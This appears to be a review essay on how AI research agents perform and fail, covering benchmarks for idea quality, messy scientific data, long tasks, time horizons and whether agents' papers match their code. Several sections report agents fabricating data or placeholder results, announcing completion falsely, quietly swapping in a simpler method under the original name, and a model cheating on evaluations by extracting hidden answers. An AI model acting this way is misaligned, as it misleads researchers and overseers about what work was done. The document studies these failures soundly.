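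The best ideas were much better than the average. One reached 69.4% on the mathematics task, slightly above the 68.8% scored by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. It removed two components of GRPO and tuned the remaining settings. On the training task, the best idea cut the time to reach a target from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. Both results are the best of hundreds of attempts, and the team did not test whether the ideas would also help larger models or work on other data.

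### Failed runs as a training signal

An automatic score can also serve as a reward for training a model to have better ideas. Si and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-30B, an open model. The reward was the accuracy an idea achieved on the mathematics task, and 1 divided by the loss, a measure of prediction error, on the training task. An idea whose code failed received zero.

A score of zero can mean either that the idea was bad or that the system could not write the code. Failures were most common when an idea involved complicated changes or needed software that was not installed. Si and colleagues describe the resulting zeros as noise in the reward, because promising ideas received the lowest possible score for reasons unrelated to their quality.

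The errors also bias training toward safe ideas. An idea's expected reward is p · s, where p is the probability that its code runs and s is its score if it does. Suppose an ambitious idea would reach 60% accuracy but its code runs only half the time. Its expected reward is 0.30. A safe idea that reaches 45% and runs 95% of the time has an expected reward of about 0.43, so training favours it even though the ambitious idea scores higher when it runs.

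The results fit this explanation. The average reward rose on both tasks, but the best reward in each round showed no clear improvement. On the training task, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. The average reward there rose from 0.194 to 0.246. An idea that matched the original code's performance would have earned 0.307, so the same rise could occur if the share of ideas that ran went from 63% to 80% and none of them beat the original.

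### Weak ideas and weak execution together

When competent researchers faithfully carried out the agent's ideas in these experiments, most of the ideas' apparent advantage disappeared. This undermines the assumption that agents have good ideas and lack only the skill to implement them. Weak implementation is also a real problem, and it makes weak ideas harder to detect, because nobody learns whether an idea was any good if the code crashes.

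Researchers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same results. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a dissertation that includes the automated experiments, Yang (2026) concludes that the main bottleneck is now whether AI can produce "good ideas that generalize beyond narrow benchmarks", but acknowledges that the system could not run many promising ideas. Language models also interpreted this evidence differently in a test described in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), where they read a summary matching these findings and chose what to study next. Claude Opus 4.5 treated the completion rate of over 90% as a sign that execution was a secondary concern, while GPT-OSS 120B chose to improve the system to handle complex ideas.

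The quality of ideas remains a problem in newer work. *IdeaTaste* (November 2026) compared agents' proposals with the research that people pursued. The agents matched those ideas at only about 18% of the human level. Their proposals were also rated lower than the human papers, mainly on execution. An unmatched idea isn't necessarily bad, since it could be original, but the unmatched proposals fell furthest behind on execution.

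The strongest evidence in the agents' favour comes from a setting where they could test many ideas with few resources. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception in small models. For seven of these faults, the team also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

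The comparison favoured the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, which the researchers could not do, and because their result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the human ideas often failed too. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. Experienced researchers also find it hard to know in advance what will work, and the agents had the advantage of testing repeatedly. Testing that often depends on experiments that take about half an hour and have a fixed score, unlike the 100-hour projects in the 2025 study.

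## Why do data formats, files and tools cause failures?

Most of the experiments so far were in machine learning, where datasets are usually tidy and a few well-known Python packages handle most tasks. In other sciences, an agent has to read files from instruments and archives, work out what the numbers mean and pass them to specialist programs. *scBench* (2026) tests agents on 394 routine problems in single-cell biology, which measures gene activity in individual cells. It reports that agents often fail at steps that depend on messy real data. Some of these mistakes stop the program at once, while others leave a result that looks fine.

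### A missing value that looks like a measurement

Suppose a weather station's file should hold 100 temperature readings. Ninety-five of them average 15.0 °C and five are missing. Many archives fill such gaps with a number that could not be a real reading, such as −999. An agent that averages the whole column without removing the gaps gets

(95 × 15.0 + 5 × (−999)) / 100 = −35.7.

If the file marks the gaps with 0, the same code gives

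(95 × 15.0 + 5 × 0) / 100 = 14.25.

A mean of −35.7 °C is easy to notice, but 14.25 °C looks plausible. In general, the error is f · (c − m), where f is the share of readings that are missing, c is the code for a gap and m is the mean of the real readings. The closer the code is to real values, the smaller the error and the harder it is to spot. Even a small error can distort a comparison, because a second station with the same true mean and no gaps will appear to differ by 0.75 degrees.

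A data file might mark a gap with a word such as "missing". Code that tries to average words and numbers will usually crash, which takes time to fix, but the error message shows the agent what went wrong. A wrong average, such as 14.25, produces no error message, so the agent will probably use it in every later step, and the error can end up in the conclusions.

Agents can fix crashes in their programs and still produce wrong results, as *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows. The benchmark contains 102 tasks from 44 published papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science and psychology. For each task, the agent receives a dataset and an instruction and must write a Python program. A script then runs the program and checks the output, for example by testing whether a model that predicts drug toxicity is accurate enough.

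| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best of three attempts | Program ran and saved its output | Output was correct | Ran, but output was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the program in one pass | 51.0% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Running and revising the program | 92.2% | 32.4% | 59.8% |

Being able to run the code almost doubled the success rate and removed most crashes. But the share of programs that ran and gave a wrong result also rose, from a third to about 60%. Chen and colleagues read 100 failed runs and found that the main problem in 59 of them was code that ran but did the wrong thing.

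### Guessing what is in a large file

A scientific dataset is usually far too big for a model's context window, so the agent prints the first few rows or a list of columns and writes code that assumes the rest looks the same. That assumption fails if, for example, the first missing value is in row 5,000, or a column changes units partway through because the laboratory replaced an instrument.

Researchers have documented this problem mostly in broad terms. In 2026, *SciAgentArena* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) tested 18 agents on about 200 biomedical tasks and sorted the recurring errors by type. Agents inspected the data or its context too little in four areas: drug discovery, genetics, health records and "omics" (large-scale measurements of genes and other molecules). No other type of error appeared in as many areas. However, this category covers more than reading only part of a file, and the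 list doesn't show how often each error occurred.

To build *HeurekaBench*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) had a language model assemble analysis scripts from the code of published papers. People then ran the scripts and were allowed to make small repairs, such as renaming columns to match the dataset. Guessing a column name wrong is one of the milder errors of this kind because it usually causes a crash.

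Large datasets can also cause failures directly. When Panigrahi and colleagues compared three agents, one crashed on large datasets and another was slow and expensive. The researchers therefore limited the comparison to datasets under 750 megabytes, which left 22 of their 50 open-ended questions.

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) includes large data files. In each of its 20 tasks, an agent must repeat the analysis of a published biology study from its raw data, which ranges from 7 to 241 gigabytes. The agent has 24 hours and a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. The score is the share of required output files that closely match the originals. Across 13 models, the average score was 0.37 for datasets under 50 gigabytes, 0.34 for those between 50 and 100, and 0.10 for larger ones. The steep drop suggests that agents have particular trouble once the data no longer fit in memory,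 though the larger tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

### Fields whose meaning is missing or wrong

A column called "temp" may be in Celsius or kelvin. Some genomic file formats count positions from 0 and others from 1, and "sample 3" can refer to different patients in two tables. The explanation is often in a separate document, or only in the memory of the person who collected the data.

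In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would examine the data or simply trust a wrong label. In their data on immune cells from melanoma, a skin cancer, one field records whether a cell was found alone or attached to a tumour cell. For one task, they swapped the two labels and left all the measurements unchanged. Many models altered the result to fit the expected biology. Others partly followed the data but drew too broad a conclusion. Because the error was planted, the test does not measure how often agents encounter bad labels.

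Errors in units are hard to detect because they preserve the pattern in the data. Temperatures in kelvin correlate perfectly with the same temperatures in Celsius. To catch such errors, Koch and colleagues compare the agent's numbers with the published ones using Lin's concordance correlation:

CCC = 2 · s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

s_xy is the covariance of the two sets of numbers, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. The last term lowers the result when one set is shifted relative to the other. If the temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, confusing kelvin with Celsius gives 50 / (50 + 273.15²), which is less than 0.001, even though the ordinary correlation is 1. An agent doing new research cannot run this check because it has no published numbers to compare with.

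### Data nested inside scientific formats

A simple text table has rows and columns, while an HDF5 file, which many sciences use, is organized more like folders of arrays with notes about them. NetCDF files in climate science and FITS files in astronomy also combine arrays with descriptions such as units. A common single-cell format built on HDF5, h5ad, can hold both raw counts and adjusted values for the same cells, so an agent that picks the wrong array gets numbers of the right shape and no error message.

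The software an agent uses to read a file can also change the result. A NetCDF file can contain a setting that marks −999 as missing data. Packages made for NetCDF usually apply this setting and treat those values as missing. A general HDF5 package can also open recent NetCDF files, but it returns −999 as an ordinary number. The same weather file could therefore give a mean of 15.0 or −35.7, depending on which package the agent chose.

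Liu and colleagues list wrong assumptions about data structure among the recurring errors in omics tasks. In ScienceAgentBench, programs often ran into trouble when loading their data. Evaluators scored each stage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs from 0 to 100. Almost all the successful programs got full marks for data loading, while a quarter of the failed ones scored below 50 on it. These analyses don't break down errors by format, so we can't tell from them whether HDF5, NetCDF or FITS causes the most trouble.

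The most worrying response to a loading problem was to make up the data. Chen and colleagues found that an agent that could not load the real dataset might write code to simulate one so that the program would run, hiding the failure. Koch and colleagues still found invented or placeholder outputs in 2026, mostly in the lowest-scoring attempts.

### Software that changes between versions

A package update can rename a function or remove one of its options, and two packages may need different versions of a third. Language models are trained on code written for many versions, so they sometimes call functions in ways the installed version does not accept.

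In one run published by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o was analysing breathing signals with NeuroKit2, a package for physiological data, when a function rejected an option the agent had supplied. The agent searched online for the documentation and found an old version of the site, with a notice that the new documentation was elsewhere. It tried the search box, got a message that JavaScript had to be turned on, then scrolled down to look for results. The error was easy to see, but finding the right instructions took several steps.

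Faulty software setup accounted for 19 of the 100 failed runs the team read. When a specialist package did not work, the agents tended to avoid it. For example, they trained a random forest, a simple general-purpose model, instead of the deep-learning models in the chemistry package DeepChem. The program then ran, but it used a different method.

A higher crash rate is not always a bad sign. When experts told Claude 3.5 Sonnet which tools and formulas to use, the share of its programs that ran fell from 92.2% to 86.3%, but the share that were correct rose slightly, from 32.4% to 34.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra errors to the recommended tools being less familiar. Without the advice, the agents sometimes wrote programs that ran but did little of value, such as producing an empty figure. The gain in correct programs was only two tasks, so it is weak evidence that the advice helped.

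The hard level of CORE-Bench tests installation more directly. Nadgir and colleagues found that installation problems now rarely cause agents to fail there, but the benchmark includes only code that is known to work. Version conflicts are still among the recurring errors that Liu and colleagues found in omics and drug-discovery tasks.

### Specialist programs and their input files

Many simulation programs take their instructions from a text file with strict rules. ORCA, a quantum chemistry program, requires a molecule's charge and its spin multiplicity, which depends on the number of unpaired electrons. For an ordinary oxygen molecule, the multiplicity is 3. If an agent enters 2, the program stops, because no molecule with 16 electrons can have that value. If it enters 1, the calculation runs and returns the energy of a different state of the molecule.

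*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of such programs. It tests twelve models on 97 tasks, mostly in chemistry and materials science, with some in molecular simulation and biology. Each task supplies the data and software and lists the files the agent must deliver, such as tables, figures, code and a report. In one task, the agent uses 18 microscope images to measure how fast cells close a wound, compares two groups and writes up the method. An agent passes a task only if it meets essentially every requirement.

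The best agents passed 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%). Exact input files do not seem to have been the main obstacle, because pass rates were highest in quantum chemistry, which uses ORCA, and molecular dynamics, which uses LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. The best agent passed 60% of the tasks in quantum chemistry and 38% in molecular dynamics. No agent passed more than 9% in materials characterisation or 4% in analytical chemistry. These results show that agents can often write working input for well-known simulation programs, but they do not rank the fields by difficulty, because the requirements differ between fields.

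Less familiar tools may be a bigger problem. When Panigrahi and colleagues had a language model recreate published analyses, its code sometimes fabricated the use of specialist tools, or their results. One example was CellPhoneDB, which looks for signals between cells. The team turned these cases into a 12-question test for Biomni, an agent with a component that selects suitable tools from a large collection. Without this component, the average score fell from 2.15 to 1.56 out of 5 for one model and from 1.92 to 1.80 for another. The test is small and the models are old, but the results suggest that agents need help finding the right tool as well as using it.

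### Outputs that are missing or mislabelled

An analysis is of little use if the next program or person can't find the result. Koch and colleagues give a missing, empty or unreadable file a score of zero. They score other files by multiplying several measures. For a typical table of numbers, these are how well the rows match the original, how well the columns match and how closely the values agree. A file passes if its score is at least 0.8, so a low value on any one measure is enough to fail it.

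Claude Opus 5 lost many points this way. In a study of plant immunity, it named columns after plant strains, for example writing "Col-0" instead of the required "col0_tpm", so the grading program treated the columns as missing. Similar mistakes in two other tasks helped lower its overall score to 0.41, seventh among the 13 models. Without those three tasks, it would have come second with 0.455, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.458. A biologist could probably have understood the renamed columns, but an automated analysis that expected the original names would have failed.

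In other attempts, the agent never wrote the file because it ran out of time or announced too early that it had finished. Koch and colleagues found that stopping early was about twice as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of attempts as in all attempts. The agent's closing message does not reliably show whether the work is complete. Su and colleagues found that 641 of their 849 failed Claude Code runs (75.5%) ended with a message containing words that suggested completion.

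### Scores on real scientific data

The benchmarks differ in how much of the preparation they leave to the agent.

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | Software | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (2024) | Prepared datasets with a preview | Installed automatically for grading | 42.2% of tasks (o1-preview) |
| HeurekaBench (January 2026) | Single-cell datasets from published studies | Supplied with the agent | 2.58 out of 5 (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
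| scBench-Long (June 2026) | Raw or nearly raw data, with no set method | Depends on the harness | 25.4% of runs (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| FrontierChallenge (August 2026) | Fixed data and a list of required files | Supplied | 20.6% of tasks (GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6) |
| BixBench3 (August 2026) | Raw data and instructions on method | Agent installs specialist tools | 0.48 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

These scores are not comparable because the benchmarks have different tasks and standards for success. The work has also become more demanding. The original BixBench, from 2025, consisted of short analyses, such as counting how many microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes) remained statistically significant after a correction. An attempt at one BixBench3 task takes 6.8 hours on average and produces several linked files. Koch and colleagues conclude that agents can now carry out many steps in sequence,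 each about as hard as a whole task in the original.

scBench-Long has 21 questions about single-cell studies, and an agent passes only if its final answer is exactly right. Scores have risen quickly. In July 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 42.5%. It also gave Claude Opus 4.8 a slightly higher score than the paper did, so the two sets of results may not match exactly. Diks and colleagues write that the recurring failures "were not simple tool-use failures". The agents often completed individual steps correctly and then drew the wrong biological conclusion. Failed runs still earned an average of 58.7% when language models graded them on their intermediate steps.

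Su and colleagues found a similar gap between partial and complete work. The best average score was 87.9 out of 100, but no agent passed more than 20.6% of the tasks. In electrochemistry and environmental science, the best average was 94.9, but no agent passed any of the six tasks. The strict pass rule explains part of this gap, since one missing detail fails a task. Some caution is also warranted because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, graded some of the requirements, and Apodex, the company behind the benchmark, entered its own model.

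Scores on SciAgentArena vary widely by task. The best agent scored 80 for predicting disease risk from genetic data but 29.4 for finding genes whose activity differs between groups of cells. The agents did well when the analysis followed a fixed sequence of steps, but they tended to choose popular default methods whether or not these suited the data.

### Which failures have become rare?

Crashes now rarely determine whether a strong agent succeeds. Su and colleagues found at least one tool error in 94.2% of successful Claude Code runs and 80.7% of failed ones. The successful agents had recovered from their errors. In AutoResearchEval, a benchmark for research agents, engineering faults made up only 7.9% of recorded failures.

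Agents also get stuck less often. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet struggled with the harness's file-editing commands in 23 of the 50 failed OpenHands runs that Chen and colleagues read, often repeating the same command. In BixBench3, none of the 65 highest-scoring attempts got stuck in such a loop, and only one stopped early. But attempts that get stuck are unlikely to score highly, so this is better evidence about good runs than about the models themselves.

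Very large datasets and fields that agents misinterpret remain serious problems. Even a strong model can ignore an explicit instruction about file layout, as Claude Opus 5 did. Wrong settings may become a more prominent problem as agents improve. Koch and colleagues found that the worst attempts were less likely than others to use the right method with the wrong settings, probably because a run has to get quite far before anyone can judge its settings. A language model reviewed and labelled each attempt, so the labels are only a rough guide.

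### Do prepared environments hide failures?

CORE-Bench comes closest to directly testing whether software setup causes failures, because its medium level includes instructions for setting up the environment and its hard level does not. In 2024, agents did far better with the instructions, so providing them hid a large weakness in software setup. That gap has almost closed for the strongest agents, at least on published code that is known to work.

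The way researchers select tasks can also hide problems. Chen and colleagues dropped four of their first 110 tasks because the programs took too long to run or were difficult to set up. Koch and colleagues ran some models on their draft tasks and corrected faults in the instructions, data and grading. This makes the scores fairer, but it removes some of the confusion an agent would meet in ordinary work.

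*AutoSciBench* (2026), by researchers at Genentech and the Korean university KAIST, suggests that having to work from raw data can lower agents' accuracy substantially. Their system writes benchmark tasks, examines how agents solve them, and revises them to block shortcuts and make agents go back to the raw data. Agents' average accuracy was 22.4 percentage points lower than on existing benchmarks in computational biology and 25.5 points lower in materials science. Not all of the drop comes from handling raw data, since the revised tasks also require more interpretation and the system is designed to keep them difficult.

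Besides software, an agent needs information to interpret its data. In one FrontierChallenge task, the agent tracks a chemical reaction using a photograph of a plate on which the compounds have separated into spots. It also receives a map of the samples, the expected position of each compound, the correction factors and the rule for deciding when the reaction is finished. In a working laboratory, some of this information might exist only in a chemist's notebook. An agent without it would have to ask or guess, and a wrong correction factor would still produce a smooth, believable curve.

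## Why do long tasks fail when most single steps succeed?

An agent that recovers from most of its errors can still fail a long study. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to struggle more with carrying out a sequence of actions than with any single step. Part of the reason is that even a low error rate adds up over many steps. Agents also make mistakes that only matter in long runs, such as forgetting a decision or abandoning an experiment too soon.

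### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose a study takes n steps and each one succeeds with probability p. Suppose also that errors are independent, that the agent never repairs them, and that a single error ruins the study. The study then succeeds only if every step does, with probability

P = p^n.

The average run in Fei and colleagues' tests took about 92 steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole run succeeds about 40% of the time (0.99^92). At 95% per step, it succeeds less than 1% of the time.

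Now suppose the agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors. A step then ruins the study with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), so

P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n.

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99 and the agent repairs a fraction r = 0.9 of its errors, the run succeeds about 91% of the time. Repairing that many errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many.

But an agent can repair only the errors it notices. If half of its errors are silent failures and it repairs all the others, r is 0.5 and the run succeeds about 63% of the time. Better debugging can't raise that figure, because the agent already fixes every error it notices.

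### Where the model is wrong

An experiment in *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) can serve as a rough test of this model. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses the code of four published machine-learning papers with some functions removed. The agent reads the paper, writes the missing functions and runs the experiments. It passes if every result is within 5% of the original code's result.

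With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks. If two missing functions were two independent chances to fail, it should have passed 0.365², or 13.3%, of the tasks with two missing. It passed 9.6%. GPT-4o fell from 35.3% to 8.5%, against a predicted 12.5%. Assuming independence is roughly right for these tasks but slightly overestimates success. Chance may explain the difference, since Kim and colleagues used at most 100 tasks per setting. Removing a second function also removes code that could have helped the agent write the first.

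The assumption of independence fails badly when an agent repeats the same task, because a model that misreads an equation once will probably misread it again. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 35.3% with one attempt to 48.2% with five, counting a task as solved if any attempt passed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 31.8% to 42.2%. If every attempt had an independent 35.3% chance of success, GPT-4o would have solved 1 − 0.647^5, or 89%, of the tasks. The gain was much smaller because the agent tended to fail the same tasks each time.

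Errors within a run can also be related. A wrong unit at the start may spoil ten later steps, while another run avoids the problem. For a given average error rate, this clustering leaves more runs free of errors than p^n predicts, where p is the chance that a step succeeds and n is the number of steps, because that formula assumes independent errors.

Many errors are also harmless or easy to repair. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested an agent using GPT-5 on five machine-learning research problems. About 15% of the agent's actions returned an error. If every error had ended the run, only about 4% of runs would have completed 20 steps. Instead, the agent produced a valid result for the main part of the task in 12 of 15 runs.

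Repairing a crash doesn't always produce correct code. In AutoExperiment, the agents' first version crashed 69.4% of the time. They then got the code to run in 29.1% of runs, but it was also correct in only 18.6% of runs. More than a third of the repaired programs still gave wrong results.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers often report whether an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. Someone who relies on the agent may care more about whether it succeeds every time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the two probabilities are

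at least once: 1 − (1 − q)^k

every time: q^k.

If an agent succeeds on half of its attempts (q = 0.5) and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts (k = 5) and a 3% chance of solving it all five times. These two rates are closer together when errors are correlated across attempts. If an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both rates are 50% across the full set of tasks.

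Success in one of several attempts is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked. Kim and colleagues knew the correct results, but a researcher with a new question would not. When Kim and colleagues had the model choose among its own answers, its score improved somewhat but remained well below the score for five attempts.

ResearchGym shows that an agent's best run can be misleading. Garikaparthi and colleagues built each of its five tasks from a 2025 conference paper, keeping the data, scoring code and existing methods but removing the paper's new method. The agent had to invent a method that would beat the existing ones. It had three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model usage per attempt.

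The agent beat the supplied baselines in 1 of the 15 runs. On average, it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, which mostly test the method on different datasets or settings. In the successful run, the task was to explain the predictions of models that analyse data over time. The agent scored 0.589, compared with 0.448 for the best baseline and 0.463 for the paper's own method. It kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors without repeating work.

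Most other results varied widely. One task was to train an image classifier on new categories without making it forget old ones. The agent's best run reached 80% accuracy, close to the baseline's 87%, but its average over three runs was 31%. Reporting only the best run would have made the agent look much more dependable than it was.

Newer models finished more of the work. With 24 hours and $20, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed 43% of the sub-tasks and GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex completed 63%, but none of their main scores beat the baselines. The larger budget probably explains little of the improvement, because Garikaparthi and colleagues gave GPT-5's best runs another 12 hours and $10, and their results didn't improve. The more recent FrontierChallenge results show a similar gap between partial and complete success.

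### Losing track of earlier decisions

When the harness compacts a long conversation, it can drop early instructions. Suppose the original plan reserves some data for a final test. If the compacted version keeps the latest accuracy figures but omits this rule, the agent may use the reserved data to tune its method. The code will still run, but the final score will overstate how well the method works on new data.

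*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, describes four projects in which agents lost information. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the studies, and Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the experiments. Three projects failed. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. That project analysed the answers of existing models, so it had no long training run that could go wrong.

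The coding agent often chose its own hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) instead of using those in the plan, so it was unclear which conditions each experiment had tested. The agent also misremembered functions it had written earlier and called them incorrectly. When it wrote a paper, it relied on recent files and left out the original motivation.

Trehan and Chopra put the settings in a separate file and told the agent to log its decisions after every session. This helped, but the growing number of logs and other files became another problem. They based their findings on observation and did not count how often each fault occurred.

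A similar lapse appears in *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 tasks in language-model research by Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025). An agent started a job on one graphics processor. Fifty-five steps later, while that job was still running, the agent launched a training run that needed every processor on the same machine, and the run failed for lack of memory. The harness summarised the earlier half of the conversation whenever the conversation neared the model's length limit, but it is unclear whether the summary omitted the job or the model overlooked it.

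### Replacing a hard method with an easier one

One of Trehan and Chopra's failed projects was meant to combine a learned model of an unpredictable environment with a tree search, which compares possible sequences of actions. The training program completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour. When it hit the time limit, Claude Code treated the delay as a fault in the method, dropped the tree search, and wrote a simpler, standard algorithm under the original name.

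A separate agent reviewing the results noticed the change. It also found that the experiment could not have tested the idea, because the new method and the baseline both scored almost perfectly on an easy game. Solving the engineering problem would therefore not have saved the study. In another project, a single mistake in the baseline led the agent to make one simplification after another instead of finding the cause.

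Simplifying a method can be reasonable if the agent reports the change and checks that the new version still answers the research question. But an agent under time pressure may focus on getting the program to finish, and simplifying the method is often the quickest way to do that.

### Using time and computing power badly

InnovatorBench allows agents up to 36 hours for some tasks. In one run, an agent had 21 hours left and its training was going to take about 10, but it stopped the training to try something faster and got a worse result. GPT-5's runs ended early because it repeated actions too rapidly once training began.

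These habits hurt performance on tasks that needed long training. InnovatorBench scores run from about 0 for the baseline to about 80 for the original researchers' solution. GPT-5 scored 60.1 for building software around a language model, but close to zero for designing loss functions and rewards, the signals used in training. Claude Sonnet 4 could wait for a training run to finish and had the best overall average, at 24.0.

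Agents can also wait too long. In a ResearchGym run with Claude Code, a training log stopped changing at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked it at least six times that evening and saw that the time had not changed. It decided that the program was probably holding its output to write later and kept waiting, but the training had crashed. In another run, an agent using GPT-5 saw three empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes.

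Telling agents to be more patient would have helped in some of these cases and made others worse. An agent needs evidence that a job is progressing, such as an increasing step count, not just evidence that a process exists or a processor is busy.

Judging by the BixBench3 results, repetitive loops seem to be less of a problem for newer models, at least in their better runs. But some agents still use resources poorly. Those in Kirgis and colleagues' 2026 tests also left budgets unused and ignored instructions.

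### Does knowing the right idea help?

Both benchmarks tested whether agents would do better if they knew the original researchers' idea. In ResearchGym, GPT-5 completed more of the sub-tasks when given a short description of the missing method, but its results remained poor. On a reinforcement-learning task, the method required a program to generate extra training data. The agent described the method correctly, but its program never produced any data. Its average score was 71, compared with 4,101 for the original method.

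In InnovatorBench, a similar hint raised Claude Sonnet 4's score for designing loss functions from 13.0 to 22.7, but its overall average fell from 24.0 to 13.9. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent tried to copy the reference methods but made mistakes, and that the simpler methods it chose without the hint worked better.

These results support the claim that implementation held back agents in 2025, although the hints helped on some tasks. They are less informative about current models.

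### How long a task can agents complete?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, not how long the agent runs. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to human time on a set of mostly software tasks.

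Time horizons have grown quickly. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test set has few tasks long enough to challenge it.

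Estimates for later models are even less certain. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

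Half the time is a low standard for work that someone has to rely on. At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes. The compounding model predicts a smaller drop. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work, the success rate for a task of length t is

P(t) = 0.5^(t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then about 0.32h, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The measured figure is lower, which suggests that some short tasks are hard for reasons other than length. For 99% success, the same formula gives h/69, so a model with a 12-hour horizon could reliably complete only tasks of about 10 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its guide to the measure, explains that this would require many more very short tasks and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

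Two reanalyses also suggest caution about exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the rate of growth was stable, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant risk of failure per minute would not produce this pattern.

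Results from companies' own work are more modest than the test scores. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In measurements OpenAI published that November, its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

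Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these internal results with METR-style estimates and found that, at 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI capabilities, so some of the difference may come from the conversion. The kinds of task also differ. But other evidence is consistent with the shorter internal horizons. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees.

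METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. A program can pass its tests and still be unfit for use, so even an agent with a long time horizon may produce unsound work.

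## When the code runs, does it do what the paper says?

As the arithmetic study showed, an agent's code can run without doing what its paper describes. Since 2025, several teams have compared agents' finished papers with their code, logs and output files to find out how often this happens.

### Invented results in 2025

The best-known early figure comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which turned the themes of machine-learning workshops into 201 open-ended research tasks. Language models proposed ideas for all 201, but to keep the experiments manageable, the team had Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out only ten. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data, not from running the experiment.

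This is the source of the often-repeated claim that agents fabricate or invalidate their results 80% of the time. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since a 95% confidence interval for eight out of ten is about 44% to 97%. The ten tasks also tested only one coding agent.

The logs are more informative than the percentage because they show how the trouble began, often with a crash or a missing software package. Instead of stopping or reporting the problem, the agent generated plausible numbers, even when it had been instructed not to fabricate results. In these cases an implementation failure led directly to a false report, which fits the position paper's argument that implementation was the bottleneck.

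The scores also fit that argument. Language model judges gave the agents' ideas an average of about 8 out of 10, but gave complete papers between 3.8 and 4.7, depending on the model that wrote them. For soundness, the judges gave an average of 3.73, and human reviewers with experience at major conferences gave only slightly more, 4.42.

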